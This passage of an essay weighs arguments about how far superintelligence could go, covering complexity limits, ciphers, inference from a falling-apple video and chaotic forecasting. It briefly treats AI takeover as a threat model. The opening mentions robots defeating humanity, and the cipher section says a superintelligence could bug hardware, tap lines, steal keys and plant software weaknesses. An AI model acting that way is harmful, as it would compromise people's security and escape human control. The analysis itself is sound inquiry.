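Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argues that robots trying to defeat humanity wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly. They would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution.

### Where a near miss is worthless

Branwen's objections defeat the argument that AI must stay weak, because that argument fails if any of its steps is false. But they don't show that the returns to intelligence are large everywhere. A chess player benefits from being stronger than the opponent, but a laboratory that is slightly better than its rivals at searching for a drug gains little if none of them finds one.

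The objections are enough for most stipulated powers, and for all six of Bostrom's superpowers. In strategy, persuasion and engineering, an answer only has to be better than a rival's. A delivery route 1% longer than the shortest is nearly as good. But decrypting a message with a key that has 127 of its 128 bits correct produces gibberish, and if the cipher is good, nothing in the output shows that the guess was close. Approximation therefore doesn't help an attacker, who can't count on getting an easy instance either.

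Even approximation has limits, and AI has recently strengthened the case for some of them. One example is the problem of posting guards at road junctions so that every road has a guard on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. Theorists had shown that guaranteeing even 1.99 times the minimum on every map would be NP-hard if the unique games conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of approximation, was true. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. The limit on posting guards now depends only on P ≠ NP. A typical road map may still be easy, and most planners don't need a guarantee for every map.

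### A trusted limit that fell

Many results about hard problems used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It stated that for some constant *c* above zero, every method for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. P ≠ NP alone leaves open the possibility that 3-SAT takes only something like 2^√*n* steps. The strong version, SETH, held that as conditions grow beyond three variables each, no method can stay much better than trying all 2ⁿ choices.

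On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted both. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, for *n* variables and *m* conditions of any fixed length, as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)).

The letter O hides constant factors, but the second exponent, divided by *n*, still shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which is impossible if ETH is true. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. The running time in the title, 2^o(*n*), likewise means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Both algorithms count the solutions as well as deciding whether there are any, and a computer has checked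 the proofs of both results.

The refutation removed the support for many hardness results. ETH had implied that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network takes exponential time, and that no method finds a group of *k* mutual friends much faster than brute force. SETH had implied that computing the edit distance between two texts of *n* letters, the fewest single-letter changes that turn one into the other, can't be done in substantially less than *n*² time. Computational Complexity cautions that these conclusions may still be true, since refuting an assumption doesn't refute what people derived from it.

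A subexponential method can still be hopelessly slow. With an illustrative running time of 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*), *n* = 1,000 requires about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take some 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. OpenAI's actual formula, with the hidden constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, gives 2¹⁰⁵¹ steps for the same *n*, which is worse than trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ choices. On the same assumptions, it doesn't beat brute force until *n* passes 65,536.

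The real constants are far larger. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own parameters, that the version of the algorithm that achieves the formula above remains an exhaustive search until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use. Those solvers guess values and, when they hit a contradiction, record the combination that caused it so they never try it again. The result also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating a route into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

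Two other trusted conjectures were disproved by tiny margins in the same month, as Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first was that checking whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps. The second was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of *n* points in a network takes essentially *n*³ steps. Anthropic's algorithms take *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, the first algorithm saves less than 2% of the work, before counting overhead. Gasarch suggests adopting weaker conjectures, such as a minimum of *n*^1.5 steps for the first problem, "at least until AI" beats that too.

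We learn more from the episode about expert confidence than about practical computing. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow named SETH and the unique games conjecture as strong assumptions that nobody could be sure of, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. Ten years later, AI had refuted SETH and proved the unique games conjecture.

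### Is P versus NP next?

AI has also been proving that some things can't be done. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI cut this to about *n*^2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the following month that no arithmetic circuit, a calculation built from additions and multiplications, can improve on that exponent. The computer scientist William Gasarch had never considered that someone might prove such a bound.

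A second result that month came closer to P versus NP. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as an easier first step toward proving it. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n-by-n table of numbers. Except in one special kind of arithmetic, no arithmetic circuit can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. The proved minimum grows much more slowly than an exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

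P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when ETH failed, then rose to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. He thinks a proof that P ≠ NP might follow soon but won't guess when. Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP, but in Computational Complexity he expects no proof in his lifetime from people or machines, because a proof must rule out every possible fast algorithm and nobody has a good approach. A commenter there replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that ruling out every possible arrangement of spheres once looked just as hopeless. The commenter has a point, since Fortnow admits that he failed to foresee AI finding proofs at all within five years.

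Settling whether P equals NP might change less than people expect. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still handle every case anyone cares about. Fortnow asks in Computational Complexity what a fast method for NP problems would now let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

### Ciphers and how they fail

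Almost all the cryptography in daily use relies on limits that hold only if certain unproved assumptions are true, and P ≠ NP alone would not make it secure. P ≠ NP concerns the worst case, whereas a cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Shor's algorithm would do it quickly on a large enough quantum computer. For that reason, the US standards agency approved replacements in 2024 based on other problems, but their difficulty is also unproved, and a practical algorithm showing that P = NP would break all of these systems.

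The autumn's new algorithms give codebreakers no such help. An attacker can rewrite the search for a key as a 3-SAT problem, but OpenAI's method improves on exhaustive search only for problems far too large to fit in a computer.

The one-time pad is an unconditionally secure cipher. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. To send the bits 1011 with the key 0110, the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 can't tell whether the key was 0110 and the message 1011, or the key was 1101 and the message 0000. Each of the 16 possible messages matches exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so the intercepted text gives no information about which message the sender chose. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this secrecy holds against an opponent with unlimited computing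 power, so a superintelligence couldn't break the cipher by reasoning alone, even with a proof that P = NP.

The pad guarantees only that the content of a message stays secret. An interceptor can still see that someone sent a message, tell how long it is, and flip bits in transit. The users also have to deliver a key as long as all their messages combined and keep it secret, so most people use ciphers with short keys instead.

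Attackers seldom need to defeat the mathematics of either kind. *Complexity no Bar to AI* summarises the methods that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, tapped private fibre-optic lines between data centres, obtained keys through legal orders and break-ins, and introduced weaknesses into security software. A superintelligence could use the same methods. Branwen concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

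Even the one-time pad has failed in practice. During the Second World War, the Soviet organisation that printed pads for diplomats and spies duplicated thousands of pages. When two messages share a key, combining their encrypted texts cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages. American codebreakers spotted the repeats and, over the following decades, read parts of about 3,000 messages.

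## How much can be inferred from very little data?

A message encrypted with a one-time pad can be a million bits long and still contain no information about what the sender wrote. Most data are more informative, and a more intelligent reader can learn more from them. *That Alien Message* takes this idea to an extreme, claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time and falling objects follow the straightest available paths.

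The claim could mean that the superintelligence would *invent* the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries with no known use. It could also mean that the superintelligence would *list* them among the theories that might explain the images, or *believe* them to some degree, giving them a substantial probability because of what the camera recorded. Yudkowsky writes that general relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", though perhaps behind Newton's theory. This description clearly includes listing the theory, but doesn't specify how strongly the superintelligence would believe it.

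A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued against the claim that a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple, in a 2023 essay titled *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The essay treats the claim as one about belief, because a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations without deducing anything. The question is therefore whether the frames give the viewer knowledge it can use.

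### The best possible learner

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability assigned to the remaining hypotheses, and a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

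Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program 20 bits longer than another counts for about a million times less. After seeing data *x*, the method keeps only the programs whose output begins with *x*, and adds up their weights:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

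The probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1.

This method learns quickly. Suppose some program of ℓ bits generates the data. *M* starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−ℓ), because the data never rule out the true program. Whenever the method gives the correct next bit a probability below one half, *M* shrinks by more than half, so this can happen at most ℓ times, however long the data continue. For a world that a one-kilobyte program could generate, the method would make at most 8,192 such mistakes, whereas a single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 × 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits.

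AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised in 2000, adds decisions to this scheme. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit. It considers every plan of action, uses the weighted programs to predict each plan's results, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward. AIXI can therefore run experiments, but the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's claim can only watch, so only the induction part of AIXI applies to it.

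No program can implement AIXI, because none can compute *M*(*x*) exactly. That would require determining which programs will eventually output *x*. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and a way to recognise all of them would solve the halting problem. A machine can approach *M*(*x*) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how much weight is still missing.

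Trying only short programs, each with a time limit, is computable but far too slow. Even at one operation per program, Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need a year to try every program of up to about 24 bytes. A physical superintelligence would have to pick out promising theories without checking the rest, as human physicists do. Nobody knows how close such a machine could get to Solomonoff's ideal.

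### Bits that bear on the question

Solomonoff's guarantee is about predicting the next bit, and a learner can predict well without finding the right law. If two theories predict the same pixels, no number of those pixels will favour one over the other. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

odds after the images = odds before × P(images | general relativity) / P(images | rival theory).

If the last fraction equals one, the odds stay where they were, whether the images fill a kilobyte or a petabyte.

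A short video of a falling apple provides almost no evidence for choosing between general relativity and Newton's theory. At 30 frames a second, an apple released from rest at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's correction to Newton's theory is less than one part in a billion, so the two predictions differ by less than the width of an atom. Software that could locate the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre would need at least 35 trillion of these three-frame clips, or about 110,000 years of footage, to gain one bit of evidence, which is enough to double the odds of one theory over the other. Even this estimate assumes that the measurement errors average out perfectly.

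A simpler competing hypothesis is that objects accelerate downwards at a constant rate. Three frames can't test even this, because a parabola fits any three positions. They give a value for the acceleration, but it takes a fourth frame to check whether that value stays the same. Later frames add less and less information, and titotal asks what a 21st would reveal that the first 20 had not. The essay also compares a 400-megapixel camera with a Game Boy camera. In a dark room with their lens caps on, the two take about equally informative pictures.

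### Two apples and a breeze

Newton's law says that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly draw together. To a viewer who knows nothing of the Earth, titotal argues, this is evidence against the law. The force between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart is

*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. Dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The essay's figure is 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because it leaves out this division. With the correct value, apples alone in empty space would each move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, rather than a tenth of a nanometre, and would meet after about 30 hours instead of five days.

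Even with the correction, detecting the gravity between two apples with a webcam isn't feasible. The essay estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the gravitational force between the two. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect, because air flowing around the apples could also draw them together. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, but he needed weights of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

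The classic evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory comes from astronomy. The point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun shifts slightly further each century than Newton's theory predicts. The essay gives the discrepancy as 38 arcseconds, Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate. The accepted value is about 43, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. The other early test was the 1.75-arcsecond bending of starlight that grazes the Sun, which astronomers could photograph only during an eclipse.

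Several other theories would explain the falling apple at least as well as Newton's gravity, which requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship theory could also lead a viewer toward general relativity, because Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed cabin can't tell acceleration from gravity. Even with that clue, Einstein took eight years to reach the equations of general relativity.

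The essay asks readers to work out general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals at the end that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Any laws that someone could program into a simulation are therefore also candidates for the laws behind the images. This shows that a viewer can't take the images at face value, but not that a photograph of a real apple would be equally uninformative.

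### What else a photograph contains

Defenders of the claim reply that the laws of physics are short. If general relativity and quantum theory together fit into a kilobyte or so, a few megabytes of image should be more than enough to identify them. But a program that outputs the images also has to specify a camera, a lens, a planet and an apple, and most of the image's bits go towards determining these details. Solomonoff induction weights programs by their total length, counting bits that describe scenery the same as bits that describe physics, so it may give more weight to the wrong laws if they make the scenery easier to describe.

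Another reply is that general relativity only looks complicated. Its central equation takes one line when written in terms of curved geometry, and a mind used to that geometry might find it as natural as Newton's law. Solomonoff's weights also depend on a program's length, not its running time, so Einstein's equations lose no weight for being slow to solve. This is a good argument against assuming that Newton's theory must come first. But constant downward acceleration is simpler than either theory and fits the apple's motion just as well.

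The best reply is that a photograph records much more than motion. Shadows show where the light comes from, and coloured fringes at the edges of objects show that the lens bends some kinds of light more than others. The spectrum of sunlight roughly follows the curve for a glowing hot body, and the shape of that curve led Max Planck to the first quantum theory. But a webcam loses most of the spectrum, because it reduces the light at each pixel to three numbers, measured through filters whose colours the viewer doesn't know. Fitting a temperature and a brightness uses two of those numbers, which leaves one to test the curve. Even a perfect spectrum would be a clue to quantum theory rather than to gravity.

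A learner with infinite computing power could go further. Yudkowsky describes it simulating every universe with simple physics and searching for those that contain the observed data. The texture of real apples and grass comes from chemistry, so a short program for a whole universe, plus instructions for locating the camera in it, might be shorter than any direct description of the frame. Nobody has calculated how long those instructions would be. If they were short enough, the ideal learner might favour something close to real physics after one frame. Even then, whether it favoured Einstein's gravity over Newton's would depend almost entirely on which made the program shorter.

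### How much data did Einstein have?

Einstein had very few observations that contradicted Newton when he developed general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) uses this case to argue that large language models could not have made the same discovery. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, which is why all objects fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no error to learn from.

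Einstein was trying to reconcile Newton's gravity, which acts across empty space, with James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetism, which works through fields. In 1907 he realised that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration must be the same phenomenon. Zahavy calls this step abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. It differs from induction, which generalises from many cases, and from deduction, which works out what follows from given assumptions.

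Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the equations, and might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but gave them up because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. But according to Zahavy, the model couldn't come up with the assumptions, because its words have no connection to physical sensation.

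This history supports Yudkowsky in one respect, since it shows that a mind can reach general relativity without data that refute Newton. But Einstein knew a great deal that three frames of an apple do not contain, including Maxwell's equations, the experiments on the speed of light, and centuries of precise measurements of falling bodies.

Zahavy's conclusion about language models is less secure. Solomonoff induction can consider a theory without first making a prediction error. So can a system that looks for contradictions between theories, and the paper says modern AI could plausibly do this. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim about physical sensation, which is a conjecture. AI has also made conceptual progress in mathematics since the paper appeared, although Zahavy's proposal is specifically about the physical sciences. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul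 Erdős. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, called the refutation a real conceptual advance that introduced new, small-scale abstractions, though it still combined ideas already in the literature.

### Models that have read only old texts

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In a stricter version, the model could also ask for any experiment that the instruments of the period allowed, and experts would supply the result.

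Zhang describes an early attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, hoping it would arrive at quantum theory and relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of its sources without following the physics. Hla had even given it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which is the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take. The model still couldn't do the rest, so it lacked ability in general, not just the insight needed for that step.

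Other groups have built models of this kind that are larger or trained on more text. The table gives the sizes of three, taken from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) and a survey of such models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text |
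|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |

Hassabis's test doesn't work for the largest of the three models, because general relativity was already 15 years old in 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer. They have tested whether it can learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 tries at each problem, models trained on old text solved some, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

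Keeping later knowledge out of the training data has proved difficult. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books get past the filters, and talkie contains information about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany. Its developers also used two modern Claude models to train it for conversation, which they admit influences its behaviour. If such a model did produce general relativity, sceptics could reasonably suspect that the theory had been in its training data.

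Failure is even harder to interpret, because these models are weak by current standards. Levine and colleagues planned for their next model to match GPT-3, from 2020. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The failure of a model that can barely write one line of code is weak evidence about what a far stronger model could do. Such a failure also doesn't show that the evidence available in 1911 was insufficient, since Einstein needed little more.

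In a cleaner experiment on a narrower question, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, so the data were plentiful and contained a single simple law. According to Zhang, the model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. The failure was due to the learner, not the data. Keyon Vafa, the study's lead author, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team asked only whether AI had so far progressed from good predictions to a model of the world, not whether it could.

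### Which reading survives?

A superintelligence that explored mathematics widely enough could invent the equations of general relativity without observing anything. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein needed it. A superintelligence shown a video of a falling apple could probably list the equations as a hypothesis too, but the video would contribute little. Even before the first frame, Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every theory that a computer can simulate.

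The stronger claim, that three frames would give the viewer good reason to believe general relativity, fails for any physical machine anyone knows how to describe and is unproven for an ideal learner with infinite computing power. Yudkowsky's story makes a weaker claim than his remark about the apple. The humans in it are still split between two theories after ten years of studying the first frame, and they need the second frame to reject one. They later learn most of the aliens' physics from papers about the aliens' experiments.

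An actual AI would be in a similar position, because it could read the records of human experiments. titotal makes the same point, and doubts that anyone will be reassured by how little a viewer could infer from two pictures. The limit comes from having only three frames, and better data would remove it. The astronomical tables Le Verrier used in 1859 already contained the drift in Mercury's orbit that Einstein explained 56 years later.

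## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

Better data would soon distinguish Einstein's gravity from Newton's, but even an enormous improvement in data barely extends how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system. Small differences in the system's starting state grow exponentially, so every forecast of its exact state eventually fails. When it fails depends much more on the system than on the forecaster.

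Heninger and Johnson base their argument against omniscience on this fact. They reply to Laplace that approximate knowledge of a system's state can't predict its future for long, even approximately, and that no physical agent has better than approximate knowledge. Instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, outside forces act on the system, and heat and quantum effects disturb it at small scales.

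### The horizon formula

Start two copies of a chaotic system a tiny distance δ apart. After a time *t*, the distance between them is on average about

δ(*t*) ≈ δ*e*^(λ*t*),

for as long as it stays small. The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and a positive λ is the mark of chaos. Now let δ be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the starting state, and Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ*e*^(λ*t*) equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

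*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurement brings diminishing returns because the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 6.9/λ to the horizon, and another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount again. If an accuracy of one part in a thousand allows a week's forecast, two weeks require one part in a million and four weeks one part in a trillion.

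A simple artificial example shows why cleverness doesn't help. The rule is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part, and repeat. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and discards the first, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. The rule's λ is ln 2 per step. After ten steps, the leading digit is the one that started out eleventh, so someone who measured the starting number to ten binary digits knows nothing about it. Each step uses up one bit of the measurement, and reasoning can't supply the digits that weren't measured.

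More computing power doesn't help much, because the hard part is measuring the system's initial state to enough digits. The number of digits a simulation has to carry grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast, so carrying them takes little computing power.

### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts applies this reasoning to an idealised pinball table. The ball moves without friction among three round disks of radius *R* = 2 cm, which stand at least *L* = 5 cm apart. Suppose its path is off to one side by a small distance *b*. The ball then meets the disk at a point where the surface has turned by an angle of at least *b*/*R*. Reflection doubles this angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk its path is off by at least

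2*Lb*/*R* = 5*b*.

The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce, which makes λ about 1.6 per bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. A measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about four bounces. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a million times worse than atomic precision, still allows a forecast of about three bounces.

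The essay wrongly says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes atomic precision the best possible. The principle requires only that the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum, multiplied together, be at least *ħ*/2, which for a heavy object allows much finer precision than an atom's width. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between knowing its position and knowing its sideways speed leaves an error of just under 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the next disk, and the horizon becomes about 22 bounces. Atomic precision is a more realistic limit on knowing the surfaces of the ball and the disks, whose atoms vibrate with heat. The mistake hardly affects the argument, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so an error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

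Predicting those extra bounces would also require measuring the surroundings. The gravity of a 70-kilogram person standing a metre from the table shifts the ball by about 6 × 10⁻¹² metres between two disks. A forecaster who left this out would lose track of the ball after 14 bounces.

Quantum uncertainty makes the prediction horizon a limit in principle rather than one of resources. Someone who doesn't know which horse will win can usually reduce that ignorance by studying records or taking measurements. *Unpredictability, information, and chaos* explains that no further information could settle the result of some quantum measurements, because even the fullest possible description of a particle gives only probabilities for their outcomes. Treating the pinball as a quantum object doesn't remove the limit. Its wave packet widens at the same rate as the classical error until it covers the table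 and gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

The horizon's length in hours or years depends on λ. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, and *Uncertainty, incompleteness, chance, and design* (2013) recounts the physicist Wojciech Zurek's estimate that quantum mechanics forbids predicting its rotation more than 20 years ahead. *Physical limit of prediction for chaotic motion of three-body problem* (2013) suggests that the physical limit for the planets might be millions of years. Whether brains and markets amplify errors in this way is harder to determine.

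### Weather

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across chaos by accident in 1961, as *The Fourth Decimal Place That Broke the Forecast* (stadolf.eth, 2026) recounts. He restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout that gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The difference, one part in 4,000, soon changed the whole forecast.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar claim that nobody can forecast daily weather more than two weeks ahead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in the model Charney's group used doubled every five days. If the atmosphere behaved like the pinball, the two-week limit would be a resource limit, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by almost 17 days.

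Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be much less forgiving. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and small eddies turn over faster than large ones. He supposed that an error in eddies of one size spoils the forecast of eddies twice as large after about one turnover time. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives the formula. If the energy of the eddies varies with their wavenumber *k* (which doubles when their size halves) as *k*^(−*n*), the turnover time varies as

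τ(*k*) ∝ *k*^((*n* − 3)/2).

For winds on scales below a few hundred kilometres, *n* is about 5/3, so each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. An error that starts in very small eddies and works its way up to the largest, whose turnover time is *T*, therefore takes

*T* × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ...) = 2.7*T*.

The times for the different eddy sizes add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many sizes. If *T* were five days, for example, observing ever smaller eddies would extend the forecast from 5 days to 8, then 10, then 11, but never past 13.5. If *n* were 3, every size would take equally long and the sum would have no limit. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) draws the same distinction. Ordinary chaos makes long forecasts extremely difficult but not impossible, whereas Lorenz's version, which the physicist Tim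 Palmer and colleagues named the "real butterfly effect", sets a strictly finite horizon.

Friction in real air smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so eddy sizes have a lower limit. Below that size, better measurement would again lengthen the forecast at the ordinary logarithmic rate, but not by much, because the random motion of molecules also disturbs the air at those scales. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) reports that in a simplified model this noise reaches the largest eddies within a few of their turnover times.

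Lorenz's argument is a better account of why a finite horizon might exist than of how long it is. His 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged. Estimates since 1969 vary considerably, partly because they measure different things.

| Basis of the estimate | Days ahead |
|---|---|
| Theories of turbulence applied to the atmosphere | 7 to 14 |
| Mid-latitude forecasts, if starting errors fell tenfold | about 15 |
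| Detailed simulations compared with slightly altered copies of themselves | 17 in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages over many forecasts | about 23 |
| Quantum noise in sunlight | 129, give or take 7 |

The second row is from a 2019 study led by Fuqing Zhang. Penn State's *Predictability limit* reports that forecasts were then reliable for nine or ten days and could gain another four or five over the coming decades. The last row is from work by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* (Dumé, 2026) describes it as a probable maximum, and *Прогноз погоды на четыре месяца реален* (Китова, 2026) explains that arriving sunlight carries a quantum uncertainty that gradually affects the whole atmosphere. The last row can only be an outer bound, because errors in the forecast's initial state will ruin it months earlier if they grow as fast as the other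 rows suggest.

Finer simulations alone won't remove the limit on prediction. *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) finds that long forecasts have a best resolution, because small scales lose predictability fastest. Germany's weather service ran its high-resolution model only 27 hours ahead at the time.

### Thirty days, in hindsight

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, and on standard measures they beat the best physics-based forecasts for up to ten days. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error. Repeating this many times cut the average ten-day error by 86%.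 In 61 cases they adjusted the starting state to fit the following 32 days, and the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit. The changes were no larger than the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere.

The researchers had to know the later weather to find the right start, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The existence of a good start can prove little about predictability. Under the doubling rule, someone who already knows the leading digit at each of the next 30 steps can write down a starting number that reproduces them all, yet the sequence is as unpredictable as coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the start. The atmosphere is a harder test, because GraphCast's starting state had only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. Even so, *30-day forecast?* (Voosen, 2025) reported that experts were cautious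 about what the adjustments meant.

To test whether the adjusted starts were compensating for GraphCast's own faults, the researchers gave them to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days the error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, which means much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, strengthens this doubt. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Refitting the model separately for each day cut it by 87%. If changing the model works about as well as changing the starting state, a good fit doesn't show that the starting state was more accurate.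 The researchers now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit in the atmosphere, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

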